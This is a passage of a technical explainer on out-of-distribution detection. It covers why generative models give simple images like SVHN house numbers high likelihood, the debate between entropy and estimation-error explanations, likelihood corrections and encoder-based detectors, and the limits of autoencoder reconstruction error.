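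They found the same problem with FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. A Glow model trained on it gave unseen clothing 2.958 bits per dimension and MNIST's handwritten digits 1.833, a gap of about 880 bits over the 784 values in an image. Histograms showed that the whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd images could not explain the averages. PixelCNN and a VAE had the same problem on both pairs of collections. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped, because house numbers were less surprising throughout training.

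The failure disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. A Glow model trained on house numbers correctly assigned lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs, and one trained on digits did the same for clothing. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) measured this asymmetry with another flow, ResFlow. The table gives the AUROC of ResFlow's raw likelihood for each pair, including pairs with CelebA, which contains celebrity faces, and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

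| Simpler or second collection | Other collection | AUROC when trained on the other collection | AUROC when trained on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.026 | 0.997 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.028 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.016 | 0.999 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.880 | 0.979 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.635 | 0.582 |

Reversing the score to flag inputs with low surprise doesn't fix the problem. It would raise the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.974 for a model trained on CIFAR-10, but lower it from 0.997 to 0.003 for one trained on house numbers. The type of model also matters. ResFlow separated clothing from digits fairly well, but Zhang and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.097 on the same task with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN.

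Blank images had the lowest surprise of all. A plain grey square scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, and an all-black image scored 0.339 under the one trained on clothing. Random noise scored 15.773 and 8.686 respectively, so likelihood does catch some strange inputs.

### What the constant-volume test ruled out

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term in the flow's formula. When they computed the two terms separately, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be for unfamiliar images, but the volume term was higher by a larger amount. They then trained a version of Glow whose coupling layers shift numbers but never scale them, which makes the volume term the same for every image. House numbers still had the higher likelihood, so the failure can occur without a varying volume term.

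For this constant-volume model, they traced the result to the spread of the pixel values. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. The same effect occurs with a one-dimensional Gaussian model, N(0,1). Under this model, data with mean 0 and variance v have an average surprise of v/2 nats plus a constant. Data with variance 0.5 are therefore less surprising on average than data with variance 1, even when the latter are drawn from N(0,1) itself.

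A similar formula for constant-volume Glow predicts that house numbers will have the higher likelihood whatever parameters training finds. The formula relies on a rough approximation around the average image, but it also correctly predicts that moving all pixel values towards mid-grey raises the likelihood for both collections.

### Why simple images have an advantage

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer an explanation that applies to any model with a density. Let p be the model's density and q the density of the images it scores. Adding and subtracting the average of log q(x) gives

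E_q[log p(x)] = −E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))] + E_q[log q(x)] = −KL(q‖p) − H(q)

where E_q is an average over images from q. H(q) is the entropy of q, which is the average surprise that these images would have under a perfect model of their own source. Reversing the signs gives

average surprise = KL(q‖p) + H(q)

The builder wants to measure the mismatch, KL(q‖p), but the score also includes the entropy, which depends only on how varied the images are. If the OOD images have much lower entropy than the normal ones, their total surprise can be lower despite a larger mismatch.

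This can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and a model assigns heads exactly that probability. A head has a surprise of 0.152 bits and a tail 3.322 bits, so the average is 0.469 bits per toss, all of it entropy. Tosses from a second coin that always lands heads have zero entropy and a mismatch of 0.152 bits, so their average surprise under the same model is lower than the first coin's.

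The same example explains the asymmetry. Under a model of a coin that lands heads 99.9% of the time, the expected surprise is about 0.01 bits per toss. On tosses from the 90% coin, the average rises to about 1 bit, because each tail has a surprise of nearly 10 bits. Complicated data is therefore very surprising under a model of simple data, even though simple data may have an ordinary level of surprise under a model of complicated data.

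A Glow model trained on house numbers scored unseen house numbers at 2.057 bits per dimension. Since the mismatch cannot be negative, the entropy of the house numbers is at most about 2.057. The CIFAR-10 model scored them at 2.389, so their mismatch with that model is at least about 0.332 bits per dimension, or 1,000 bits per image. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, mismatch and entropy add up to 3.464, but the Glow results don't show how much of this is entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem leave that measurement to future work because entropy is hard to estimate for data with so many dimensions.

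Even if OOD images have a higher likelihood on average, many could still score below normal images, as they should. The paper rules this out with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. Let μ be the average amount by which the log-likelihood of an OOD image exceeds that of a normal one, and σ the standard deviation of that difference. The OOD image then has the higher likelihood in at least 1 − σ²/μ² of random pairs. If μ is five times σ, that is at least 96% of pairs, and the AUROC is at most 0.04.

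Simplicity also affects scores within a single collection. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) reports the log-probabilities of 50,000 ImageNet test images and finds a separate peak at high values, made up of greyscale images. In a greyscale image, the three colour values of each pixel are equal, so one value determines the other two. These images come from the same source as the rest and have low surprise only because they are easier to predict.

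Kim and Yoon tested the entropy explanation by adding faint random noise to images of house numbers, which raises their entropy. Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA failed to detect the images without noise. Once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, or roughly 2.5 of 256 brightness levels, the AUROC was close to 1. The numbers were still readable, so the digits had little to do with the score. However, noise also makes the images less like the training photographs, and the test does not separate the effect of this mismatch from the effect of higher entropy.

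### Density, probability mass and the typical set

A model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate a house number, even though it gives house numbers higher density than photographs. The 90% coin shows how both can be true. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable. However, there are about 17 trillion of these sequences, and their combined probability is 13%. About 94% of the time, the number of heads is between 85 and 95.

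Information theorists call the set of outcomes with roughly average surprise the typical set. For a sequence x of n independent tosses, the set contains every sequence that satisfies

|−(1/n) · log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

where H is the entropy of one toss and ε is a small tolerance. As n grows, the probability that a sequence falls in this set approaches 1. A sequence with 90 heads in 100 has a surprise of 0.469 bits per toss, exactly equal to H. The all-heads sequence has 0.152 bits per toss, so it lies outside the set for any tolerance below 0.317.

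Continuous data behave similarly. A standard Gaussian in d dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √d from it, because so little of the volume is near the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55, and nearly all samples are between 53 and 58 from the centre. The centre is about 2,200 bits less surprising than a typical sample, yet no realistic number of draws would produce a point near it.

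*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that images of house numbers lie in a region of high density but outside the typical set of a model of CIFAR-10, which would explain why the model doesn't generate them. The typicality test is based on this idea and flags inputs whose surprise is unusually low as well as those whose surprise is unusually high. Other researchers correct the score for an image's complexity or its intrinsic dimension.

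Wang, Dai and colleagues, in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), showed that the failure does not require a deep network. They fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 photographs, and it nearly always assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs (AUROC 0.02). They also caution against applying the idea of a typical set to images without further argument. Mathematicians have proved that samples concentrate in a typical set for certain families of distributions, but no one has shown that natural images belong to any of them.

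### The case for blaming the model

Zhang and colleagues argue that house numbers do not have high density under the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, because nobody would expect to draw one from it, even with unlimited samples. If so, a perfect model would give house numbers zero density, and raw likelihood would detect every one. They admit that this assumption is untestable, but the alternative is also awkward, because if the two distributions overlap, no detector can separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs perfectly.

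Zhang and colleagues also call the choice of typical set arbitrary, and the coin example shows why. Replacing one sequence of 90 heads in the typical set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable. If the reason for flagging everything outside the typical set is that a small set holds nearly all the probability, the new set works equally well. Yet a detector using it would accept 100 heads and reject an ordinary-looking sequence. The typical set is special only in that its members have nearly equal probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why a detector should need that.

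Their own explanation is that the models estimate density wrongly, and they show how small the error could be. In one example, a million images are equally likely and another 10,000 never occur. A model moves 1% of the probability from the first group to the second and spreads it evenly. Each impossible image now has a probability of one in a million, and each possible image has slightly less. The average surprise of the possible images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255 nats, but the model ranks every impossible image as more ordinary than every possible one. With 100 impossible images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to produce the same ranking.

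The same paper showed that PixelCNN++ can rank clothing and digits correctly. Training it to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST pictures and lower that of MNIST digits increased the AUROC from 0.097 to 1.000. The average log-likelihood of clothing pictures the model had not seen fell by less than 1%, from −1,550 to −1,562. This training used the digits the model was meant to detect, so it does not produce a detector for unknown inputs.

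The experiment also does not settle who is right. If digits really had high density but occupied a tiny volume, they would hardly ever occur, so a model could assign them a lower density and still fit almost as well. The average likelihood of normal images barely changes when the model's density in such regions is too high or too low.

### Which observations each side explains

Entropy explains why simple images score well under models of complicated ones but not the reverse, and it fits the results for grey squares and greyscale photographs. Estimation error alone could favour any kind of image, so Zhang and colleagues add that smooth images probably occupy far less volume than textured ones, since many more pixel combinations produce a texture. A small amount of probability misplaced in that smaller volume would create a high density. They also suspect that convolutional layers, which suit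 images in general, contribute to the errors.

Estimation error better explains why images that should never occur get any substantial density, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept. If the two distributions do not overlap, the mismatch KL(q‖p) under a perfect model is infinite, and no difference in entropy could outweigh it. Real models give house numbers finite surprise, so they conclude that poor fit may be part of the problem.

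Adding slight noise to the photographs would make a perfect model's density positive everywhere, though it could still be tiny. Suppose the normal distribution consists of photographs plus noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level. If a house number differed from every photograph by 20 levels at each of its 3,072 values, these differences would add over 800,000 bits to its surprise, far more than the 3,300-bit advantage that Glow gave to house numbers.

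Still, a correct density can favour outliers, and Wang and colleagues built an example. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true source of normal images, so they could approximate the true density of any image. They then made outliers by setting half of the VAE's hidden code to zero, which moves it towards the centre of the Gaussian. These outliers had higher likelihood than normal images under the true source, and a PixelCNN++ trained on 80,000 images from that source correctly scored them higher too. The outliers were designed to have this property, so the experiment proves that a perfect density can fail, but not that it would fail on house numbers.

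Newer models fail too, so the failures don't seem to come simply from the weakness of older ones. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. A continuous version of this process maps each image to noise and back, so a form of the change-of-variables formula gives an accurate estimate of the image's likelihood. Ding and colleagues trained such a model on CIFAR-10 pixels, and it still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Li and colleagues also report severe failures for a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent design, when they used its training loss as the score. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) still lists this "likelihood paradox" as a limit on likelihood-based detection.

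Given these results, better image generators alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The results are still consistent with Zhang and colleagues' argument, which is that an excellent generator can be badly wrong about images it almost never produces. Ding and colleagues attribute the problem to modelling pixels, because images with similar pixel values tend to share colour, brightness and texture but may show quite different things. When they trained a diffusion model on a CIFAR-10 classifier's representations instead, it gave house numbers higher surprise scores than photographs.

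## Correcting the likelihood score

Researchers first tried to correct the pixel-level likelihood. Each correction is based on a different explanation of why simple images have low surprise. In 2025 and 2026, several groups estimated the density of an encoder's representations instead of that of the pixels.

### Subtracting a background model

An estimated 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown, so a classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA will often receive a species it has no label for. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that likelihood did not reliably detect sequences from unlabeled species. They attribute this to background statistics, which are patterns common to the whole population that reveal little about the species. A similar problem occurs with pictures of digits, where most pixels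 are black. A model that predicts black backgrounds well gives the whole picture low surprise, whatever is in the middle.

Their remedy is a second density model, the background model, trained on randomly altered copies of the normal data. The alterations damage the content but leave much of the background intact. If p_bg(x) is the density under this model, the corrected score is

score(x) = log p_bg(x) − log p(x)

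A large black background raises both terms by a similar amount, so its effect cancels. The remaining difference is small for normal inputs because only the main model has learned their content. The score has the form of the ideal ratio, with p_bg(x) in place of the unknown p(x|OOD).

*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) quotes the original results as an AUROC of 0.997 for detecting digits with a model trained on clothing images and 0.912 for detecting house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10. It also points out two weaknesses: the background model has two settings that must be tuned, and the correction works only if both models capture the background equally well.

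### Subtracting the compressed length

Serrà and colleagues attribute the likelihood score's errors to the complexity of the whole image. They simplified images of random noise step by step, averaging the pixels over larger and larger blocks until each image was one colour. The likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose as the images became simpler.

To measure complexity, they compressed images from a dozen collections with a lossless format such as PNG and divided each compressed size by the number of values in the image. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this compressed size per value and the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96. Surprise under a trained Glow model detected images of house numbers little better than compressed size alone, with an AUROC of 0.083 compared with 0.077.

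The corrected score subtracts the compressed length L(x) from the surprise, with both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

In an example with invented numbers, a photograph of a dog has a surprise of 3.5 bits per dimension and compresses to 4.5, so S is −1.0. An image of a house number has a surprise of 2.4 and compresses to 2.1, so S is 0.3. The photograph is more suspicious when the images are ranked by surprise alone, but ranking them by S reverses the order.

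This score is also a likelihood ratio. A compressor that stores an image in L bits behaves like a probability model that assigns the image a probability of 2^(−L). Because a general-purpose compressor must handle every kind of image, it can serve as a model of the distribution of OOD inputs. S is positive when the compressor assigns the image a higher probability than the model trained on normal data does.

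With a compressor called FLIF, the correction raised Glow's AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. It helped much less with CIFAR-100, whose photographs are about as complicated as those in CIFAR-10. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 rose from 0.582 to 0.736 for Glow and from 0.526 to 0.535 for PixelCNN++. The 0.736 is inflated because the comparison used CIFAR-10 images from the training set. The AUROC for unseen CIFAR-10 images against those training images should be 0.5, but it was 0.618.

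The choice of compressor also matters. Glow detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.787 using PNG, 0.950 using FLIF and 0.974 using JPEG2000. When a Glow model trained on clothing had to detect digits, JPEG2000 was the worst of the three at 0.493, while FLIF reached 0.997. Without OOD examples, a builder has no direct way to tell which compressor suits the task.

### Flagging surprise that is too low

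The typicality test by Nalisnick and colleagues leaves the likelihood alone and changes the rule for using it. For a batch of M inputs, it raises an alarm if the average surprise is too far from the model's entropy H in either direction:

|(1/M) · Σ −log p(x_m) − H| > ε

They estimate H as the average surprise of the training data, which worked better than averaging over samples from the model. To set ε, they repeatedly draw M held-out normal inputs at random, record how far each batch's average surprise is from H, and take the 99th percentile of these distances.

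The test is weak for single inputs because surprise varies a lot among normal images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surprise in bits per dimension is Gaussian, with mean 3.5 and standard deviation 0.6 for normal photographs, and mean 2.4 and standard deviation 0.5 for house numbers. A test with a 1% false alarm rate must accept any single image between about 1.95 and 5.05, so it catches only 19% of house numbers. Averaging the surprise of ten images divides the standard deviation by √10. The test can then flag any batch that averages below about 3.01, which catches more than 99.9% of batches of house numbers.

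When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, at a false alarm rate of about 1%. When Glow was trained on clothing images, the test flagged 14% of pairs of digit images and every batch of ten.

Batches help only if the unusual inputs arrive together. One knee X-ray among a hundred chest X-rays barely changes the average, and an overly simple image can offset an overly complicated one. Larger batches also don't help if the unusual inputs have the same average surprise as the usual ones. The test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. For a Glow model trained on faces, CIFAR photographs were closer to the expected surprise than unseen faces were, so no threshold could flag the photographs and accept the faces.

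Serrà and colleagues tried a version for single images, ranking them by how far each one's log-likelihood was from the average. It had an AUROC of 0.845 for house numbers but 0.458 for celebrity faces, which is worse than guessing.

### Requiring a high intrinsic dimension as well

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that the simple images with high density lie in regions of tiny volume, so the model never generates them. To find such regions, it uses the local intrinsic dimension (LID), the number of independent directions in which an input can vary while staying where the model concentrates its density. For example, a point on a circle drawn on a page has an LID of 1, because it can only move along the circle.

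One of their examples is a three-dimensional model made of two Gaussian clouds. The normal cloud is wide in two directions and very thin in the third, so its LID is 2. The OOD cloud is wide in one direction and very thin in the other two, so its LID is 1. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in the wide directions and 0.001 in the thin ones. If the model sampled from both clouds equally often, the extra thin direction would make the OOD cloud 1,000 times denser than the normal cloud at its centre. Even if only 1% of samples came from the OOD cloud, it would still be about ten times denser there.

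This also explains why the failure doesn't occur when a model of simple images is given complicated ones. Complicated images vary in many directions, so they occupy a large volume. If the model gave them high density, their total probability would be large, and the model would generate such images.

Kamkari and colleagues reject estimation error as the explanation because a flow trained on clothing gave its own generated pictures lower likelihood than digits. However, a model with estimation error can also give its own samples lower likelihood than other images. In the million-image example by Zhang and colleagues, nearly all of the model's samples are possible images, and the model gives every impossible image a higher likelihood than these.

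The detector accepts an input only if its log-likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension (LID) each exceed a separate threshold. A normalizing flow generates an image by applying a function to a Gaussian vector. To estimate the LID, the detector measures how strongly this function stretches each independent direction at that point and counts the directions stretched by more than a cutoff. No single cutoff worked for all datasets, so the cutoff for each dataset is chosen to make the counts on its training images agree with a simpler estimate based on nearby images.

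They compared this rule with the earlier corrections using the same trained flow. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Normal data | OOD data | Likelihood alone | Background model | Compressed length | Likelihood and LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.666 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.299 | 0.835 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.479 | 0.655 |
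| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.302 | 0.771 | 0.987 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.099 | 0.639 | 0.996 |

Likelihood alone works well when the normal data are house numbers, but researchers often leave these easy cases out of their tests. Kamkari and colleagues included them and found that correcting the likelihood with either a background model or the compressed length made detection worse. Photographs stand out from house numbers partly because they are more complicated, and subtracting the compressed length removes much of that difference.

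The LID rule does no worse than likelihood alone in these cases, but the way its AUROC is calculated guarantees this. With two thresholds, many pairs give the same false alarm rate, and the calculation uses the pair that catches the most OOD inputs. One such pair sets the LID threshold so low that it has no effect, so the result cannot fall below that of likelihood alone. Someone building a detector with only normal data cannot tell which pair is best, so the detector may do worse in practice.

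The background model did much worse here than in the original experiments, which used a PixelCNN rather than a flow. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists an even lower AUROC of 0.064 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The reported values for this pair of datasets are 0.912, 0.299 and 0.064, so the method clearly depends on details of the model and its tuning.

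In the same list, the background model scores 0.520 and the typicality test scores 0.548 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. These corrections mostly remove the advantage of simple images, so they help little when the two collections are equally complex and differ only in what the images show.

### Estimating density on representations

Ding and colleagues apply likelihood to a representation that reflects what an image shows. They first use an encoder, a network pretrained on a large image collection, to turn each image into a vector z, typically of 768 numbers. They then train a small diffusion model on the vectors of normal images only. The model learns the score function, ∇log p_t(z), which gives the direction in which the density of the vectors rises fastest after noise has been added up to time t.

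To score a new image, they move its vector along a path from t = 0, where there is no noise, to t = 1, where the vectors of normal images follow a Gaussian. The path obeys the probability-flow equation:

dz/dt = v(z, t) = f(z, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇log p_t(z)

where f and g describe how the diffusion process adds noise. The path itself has no randomness, so the log-density at its start can be calculated from the density at its end:

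log p₀(z₀) = log p₁(z₁) + ∫₀¹ ∇·v(z_t, t) dt

The divergence ∇·v measures how fast nearby points spread apart along the path, so the integral corresponds to the volume term in the formula for flows. The detector flags the image if log p₀(z₀) is below a threshold.

The method needs little compute because it works with short vectors. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card, and the detector then scored 1,500 vectors per second.

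Ding and colleagues used ImageNet photographs as the normal data and four other collections as OOD data. They compared the diffusion model with nearest-neighbour distance and with a residual score, which measures how much of a vector lies outside the main directions of variation. None of the three methods needs labels, and the table gives their average AUROC with encoders also trained without labels.

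| Encoder | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest-neighbour distance | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |

Changing the encoder from MAE to DINOv2 raised the AUROC of the diffusion likelihood by 0.294, while the AUROCs of different scores using the same encoder differed by at most 0.03. The choice of encoder therefore mattered much more than the choice of score. DINOv2's much larger training collection does not fully explain the difference between encoders. MAE and DINO use the same type of network and were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so the 0.234 gap in AUROC between them comes largely from their training methods. With MAE, the AUROC for iNaturalist was only 0.414, which means that its photographs of plants and animals tended to be scored as more normal than ImageNet photographs.

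Likelihood did beat nearest-neighbour distance with one encoder, a vision transformer (ViT) trained with labels, scoring 0.952 against 0.925. Adding the classifier's predicted label to the diffusion model raised its score to 0.964, slightly above Mahalanobis distance at 0.960. But nearest-neighbour distance beat the diffusion likelihood with all five of the other label-trained encoders that Ding and colleagues tested. They suggest that the longer vectors of convolutional networks, which have 2,048 or more numbers, may need a larger diffusion model.

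They also trained diffusion models with randomly chosen settings on DINOv2's representations and found that the models that fit normal data better were also better detectors. Li and colleagues had found cases where a better fit went with worse detection, both for pixels and for Gaussians fitted to representations, so a better fit does not reliably indicate a better detector.

Järve and colleagues tested the same idea with a weaker encoder, a ResNet-18 trained only to classify the normal data. The AUROC was 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, and 0.731 with the roles reversed. In the reversed case, unseen CIFAR-100 images also had lower likelihood than the training images, which suggests the diffusion model had overfitted.

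For CIFAR-10, the quality of the density model mattered. On similar OOD collections, the diffusion likelihood averaged 0.873, while a simple Gaussian fitted to each number separately averaged 0.692. On ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet categories, the Gaussian did better, averaging 0.709 against 0.522 for the diffusion model. Nearest-neighbour distance beat both on each dataset, averaging 0.906 on CIFAR-10 and 0.816 on ImageNet-200. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly tuned for 200 categories. If so, a builder could easily make the same mistake, because the model took about 19 hours to train on ImageNet-200 and they discovered its near-chance performance only when they tested it on OOD images.

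### Whether larger encoders help

Barkley and colleagues compared two detectors on encoders of increasing size, without labels or further training of the encoder. One is a Mahalanobis distance from a single Gaussian fitted to all the normal representations. The other, ReSCOPED, brings the idea of typicality to single inputs. It uses a diffusion model's score s(z) to compute

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

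where κ(z) measures how sharply the log-density curves at z. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, s(z) = −z and κ(z) = d, so T(z) = ‖z‖²/d. This is 0 at the centre, where density is highest, and about 1 for nearly all samples. ReSCOPED flags an input if its value of T is rare among the normal training data.

They tested three sizes of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, on ImageNet-200 and two collections of similar but unfamiliar categories. Mahalanobis distance's average AUROC rose from 0.707 with the small encoder to 0.797 with the medium and 0.887 with the large. ReSCOPED's rose from 0.614 to 0.834 and 0.882. The gap between the two detectors shrank with each larger encoder, and with the largest the simpler method was just as good.

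Results on text were similar. In one test, CLINC150, a detector must find requests that fit none of the tasks an assistant supports. Replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3 with the 4-billion-parameter version raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.856 to 0.903. On another test, which involves separating film reviews from other kinds of text, ReSCOPED rose from 0.764 to 0.949, nearly matching Mahalanobis distance at 0.951.

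But larger or newer encoders do not help with every kind of input. BERT, a much older language model, reached 0.965 on the film reviews with Mahalanobis distance, more than any version of Qwen3. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the AUROC of the same score fell slightly with larger versions of DINOv3, from 0.997 to 0.983, though it rose from 0.864 to 0.970 against CIFAR-100.

### Combining several encoders

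An encoder can also be useful for detecting one kind of change and nearly useless for another. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, fitted diffusion models to the representations of CIFAR-10 from three encoders. With DINOv2, the AUROC was 0.963 for detecting CIFAR-100 but only 0.568 for detecting CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise and similar corruptions. With an ordinary ResNet-50, it was 0.770 for CIFAR-100 and 0.981 for the corrupted images. CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, was the best of the three on house numbers, at 0.977.

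Bhuyan's detector converts the likelihood from each of its three encoders into a p-value, which is the share of held-out normal images with a likelihood at least as low, and uses the smallest p-value as the image's combined score. An image with p-values of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.01 therefore scores 0.01. The threshold must be stricter than for a single encoder because any of the three can raise a false alarm. If the encoders were independent, flagging every image with a combined score below 0.05 would give a false alarm rate of 14%, and a rate of 5% would require a cutoff of about 0.017. The encoders are somewhat correlated, so Bhuyan sets the threshold from the combined scores of held-out normal images.

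The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.951 for house numbers, 0.942 for CIFAR-100 and 0.963 for corrupted images. Removing any one encoder lowered the AUROC on its speciality by between 0.11 and 0.13. But each encoder also adds false alarms, so combining them can worsen results. CLIP alone did better on house numbers than all three encoders together, and leaving out ResNet-50 improved results on both house numbers and CIFAR-100.

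Nearest-neighbour distance on DINOv2 alone also beat the combination on house numbers (0.978) and CIFAR-100 (0.976), though it fell to 0.867 on corrupted images. When CIFAR-100 was the normal data, the combination dropped to 0.806 on house numbers, while the nearest-neighbour detector reached 0.881.

Developers can look for some of these blind spots without any OOD data. Bhuyan blurred normal images, added noise, and measured how far their average log-likelihood fell. It fell by 4,171 for one ResNet-50 model and by 81 for the corresponding DINOv2 model. Ranking six models by this drop gave the same order as ranking them by AUROC on the corrupted images. Six models is a small sample, and the test may not work for changes such as bad weather.

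### Choosing a detector

For everyday photographs or text, a builder should start with a strong pretrained encoder and a simple score such as nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis distance. A diffusion model takes longer to build and has rarely done much better. Comparing encoders, ideally on the kinds of input the detector is meant to catch, is a better use of time. For specialist images such as tissue slides, the comparison should include encoders trained on similar images.

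The builder should also decide whether blurred or noisy inputs ought to raise an alarm. If the classifier handles them well, DINOv2's insensitivity to corruption is an advantage, and adding ResNet-50 would mostly create unwanted alarms. Combining encoders makes more sense when any kind of change could be a problem and the builder doesn't know which to expect.

Pixel-level likelihood is still an option when no good encoder exists, as may happen with a new type of sensor. It can also detect differences that encoders miss. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, Bhuyan lists an AUROC of 0.945 on house numbers for the diffusion version of the LID rule, higher than for both the combined encoders and nearest-neighbour distance on DINOv2. A corrected likelihood needs testing on inputs both simpler and more complicated than the normal data, because a correction that fixes one case can make the other worse.

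Even the better detectors miss many OOD images. On ImageNet with DINOv2, at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal photographs, nearest-neighbour distance also accepted an average of 30.5% of OOD images (the FPR95), and the diffusion likelihood accepted 32.2%.

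## Scoring inputs by reconstruction error

Computing reconstruction error requires only a model that rebuilds its input, not an estimate of probability. Engineers use detectors based on it in factory inspection, medical imaging and video surveillance. These detectors all assume that a model trained on normal data will rebuild abnormal inputs badly, but such a model can sometimes rebuild them well.

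### How an autoencoder scores an input

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an input x, made of n numbers, into a code of d numbers, where d is usually much smaller than n. The decoder turns the code back into n numbers, x̂. The score is the mean squared error between the two:

score(x) = (1/n) · Σ_j (x_j − x̂_j)²

Training adjusts both halves together to make this error small on normal inputs. The short code, called the bottleneck, can't hold every detail, so the network has to rely on regularities in the normal data. An input that breaks those regularities should have a high reconstruction error.

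*Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026) describes a typical use. Ten autoencoders score each of 6,522 stellar spectra, and the method flags a spectrum only if several of them reconstruct it poorly. The largest errors are about 100 times the smallest.

Training doesn't ensure that an autoencoder will reconstruct abnormal inputs poorly. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, point out that training rewards the network for reproducing its input exactly, but detecting an abnormal input requires the output to differ from it. Given an X-ray with a lesion, the ideal network for detection would return the same X-ray without the lesion.

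### Zero error far from the data

An autoencoder can miss anomalies even when it can't copy everything. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, start with principal component analysis, which finds the d directions along which the normal data vary most. Let these directions be the columns of a matrix V. They have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. The code of an input x (written as a row of numbers) is xV, and the rebuilt input is

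x̂ = xVVᵀ

The directions span a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Any point on it has the form a = cVᵀ for some row c of d numbers, so its rebuilt version is

â = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The error is zero no matter how large c is, so the point can be arbitrarily far from the training data.

Suppose the training data lie on the diagonal between (0,0) and (10,10), and the code is a single number, the projection onto (1,1)/√2. The point (1000,1000) has the code 2000/√2, or about 1,414, which decodes to (1000,1000), so the error is 0. The point (5,6) has the code 11/√2, or about 7.8, which decodes to (5.5,5.5). Each coordinate is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. The detector therefore rates (5,6), which is right beside the data, as more suspicious than (1000,1000), which is at least a hundred times as far from the origin as any training example.

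The error measures only distance from the diagonal, but the code records distance along it. Training codes run from 0 to about 14, so a code of 1,414 would show that the point is unusual. Some detectors therefore add the Mahalanobis distance of the code to the reconstruction error. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) tested this combination. It raised the AUROC from 0.969 to 0.990 for distinguishing chest X-rays from other kinds of scan. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the OOD data, it raised the AUROC only from 0.032 to 0.045, so OOD inputs do not always have unusual codes.

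### Tests on non-linear networks

An autoencoder with only linear layers learns the same plane as principal component analysis if training finds the best solution, so the proof covers it too. Practical networks are non-linear, but many use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Bouman and Heskes argue that beyond the edge of the data no further units switch on or off. The network therefore acts as a linear map there, and low error can extend outwards much as it does along the diagonal.

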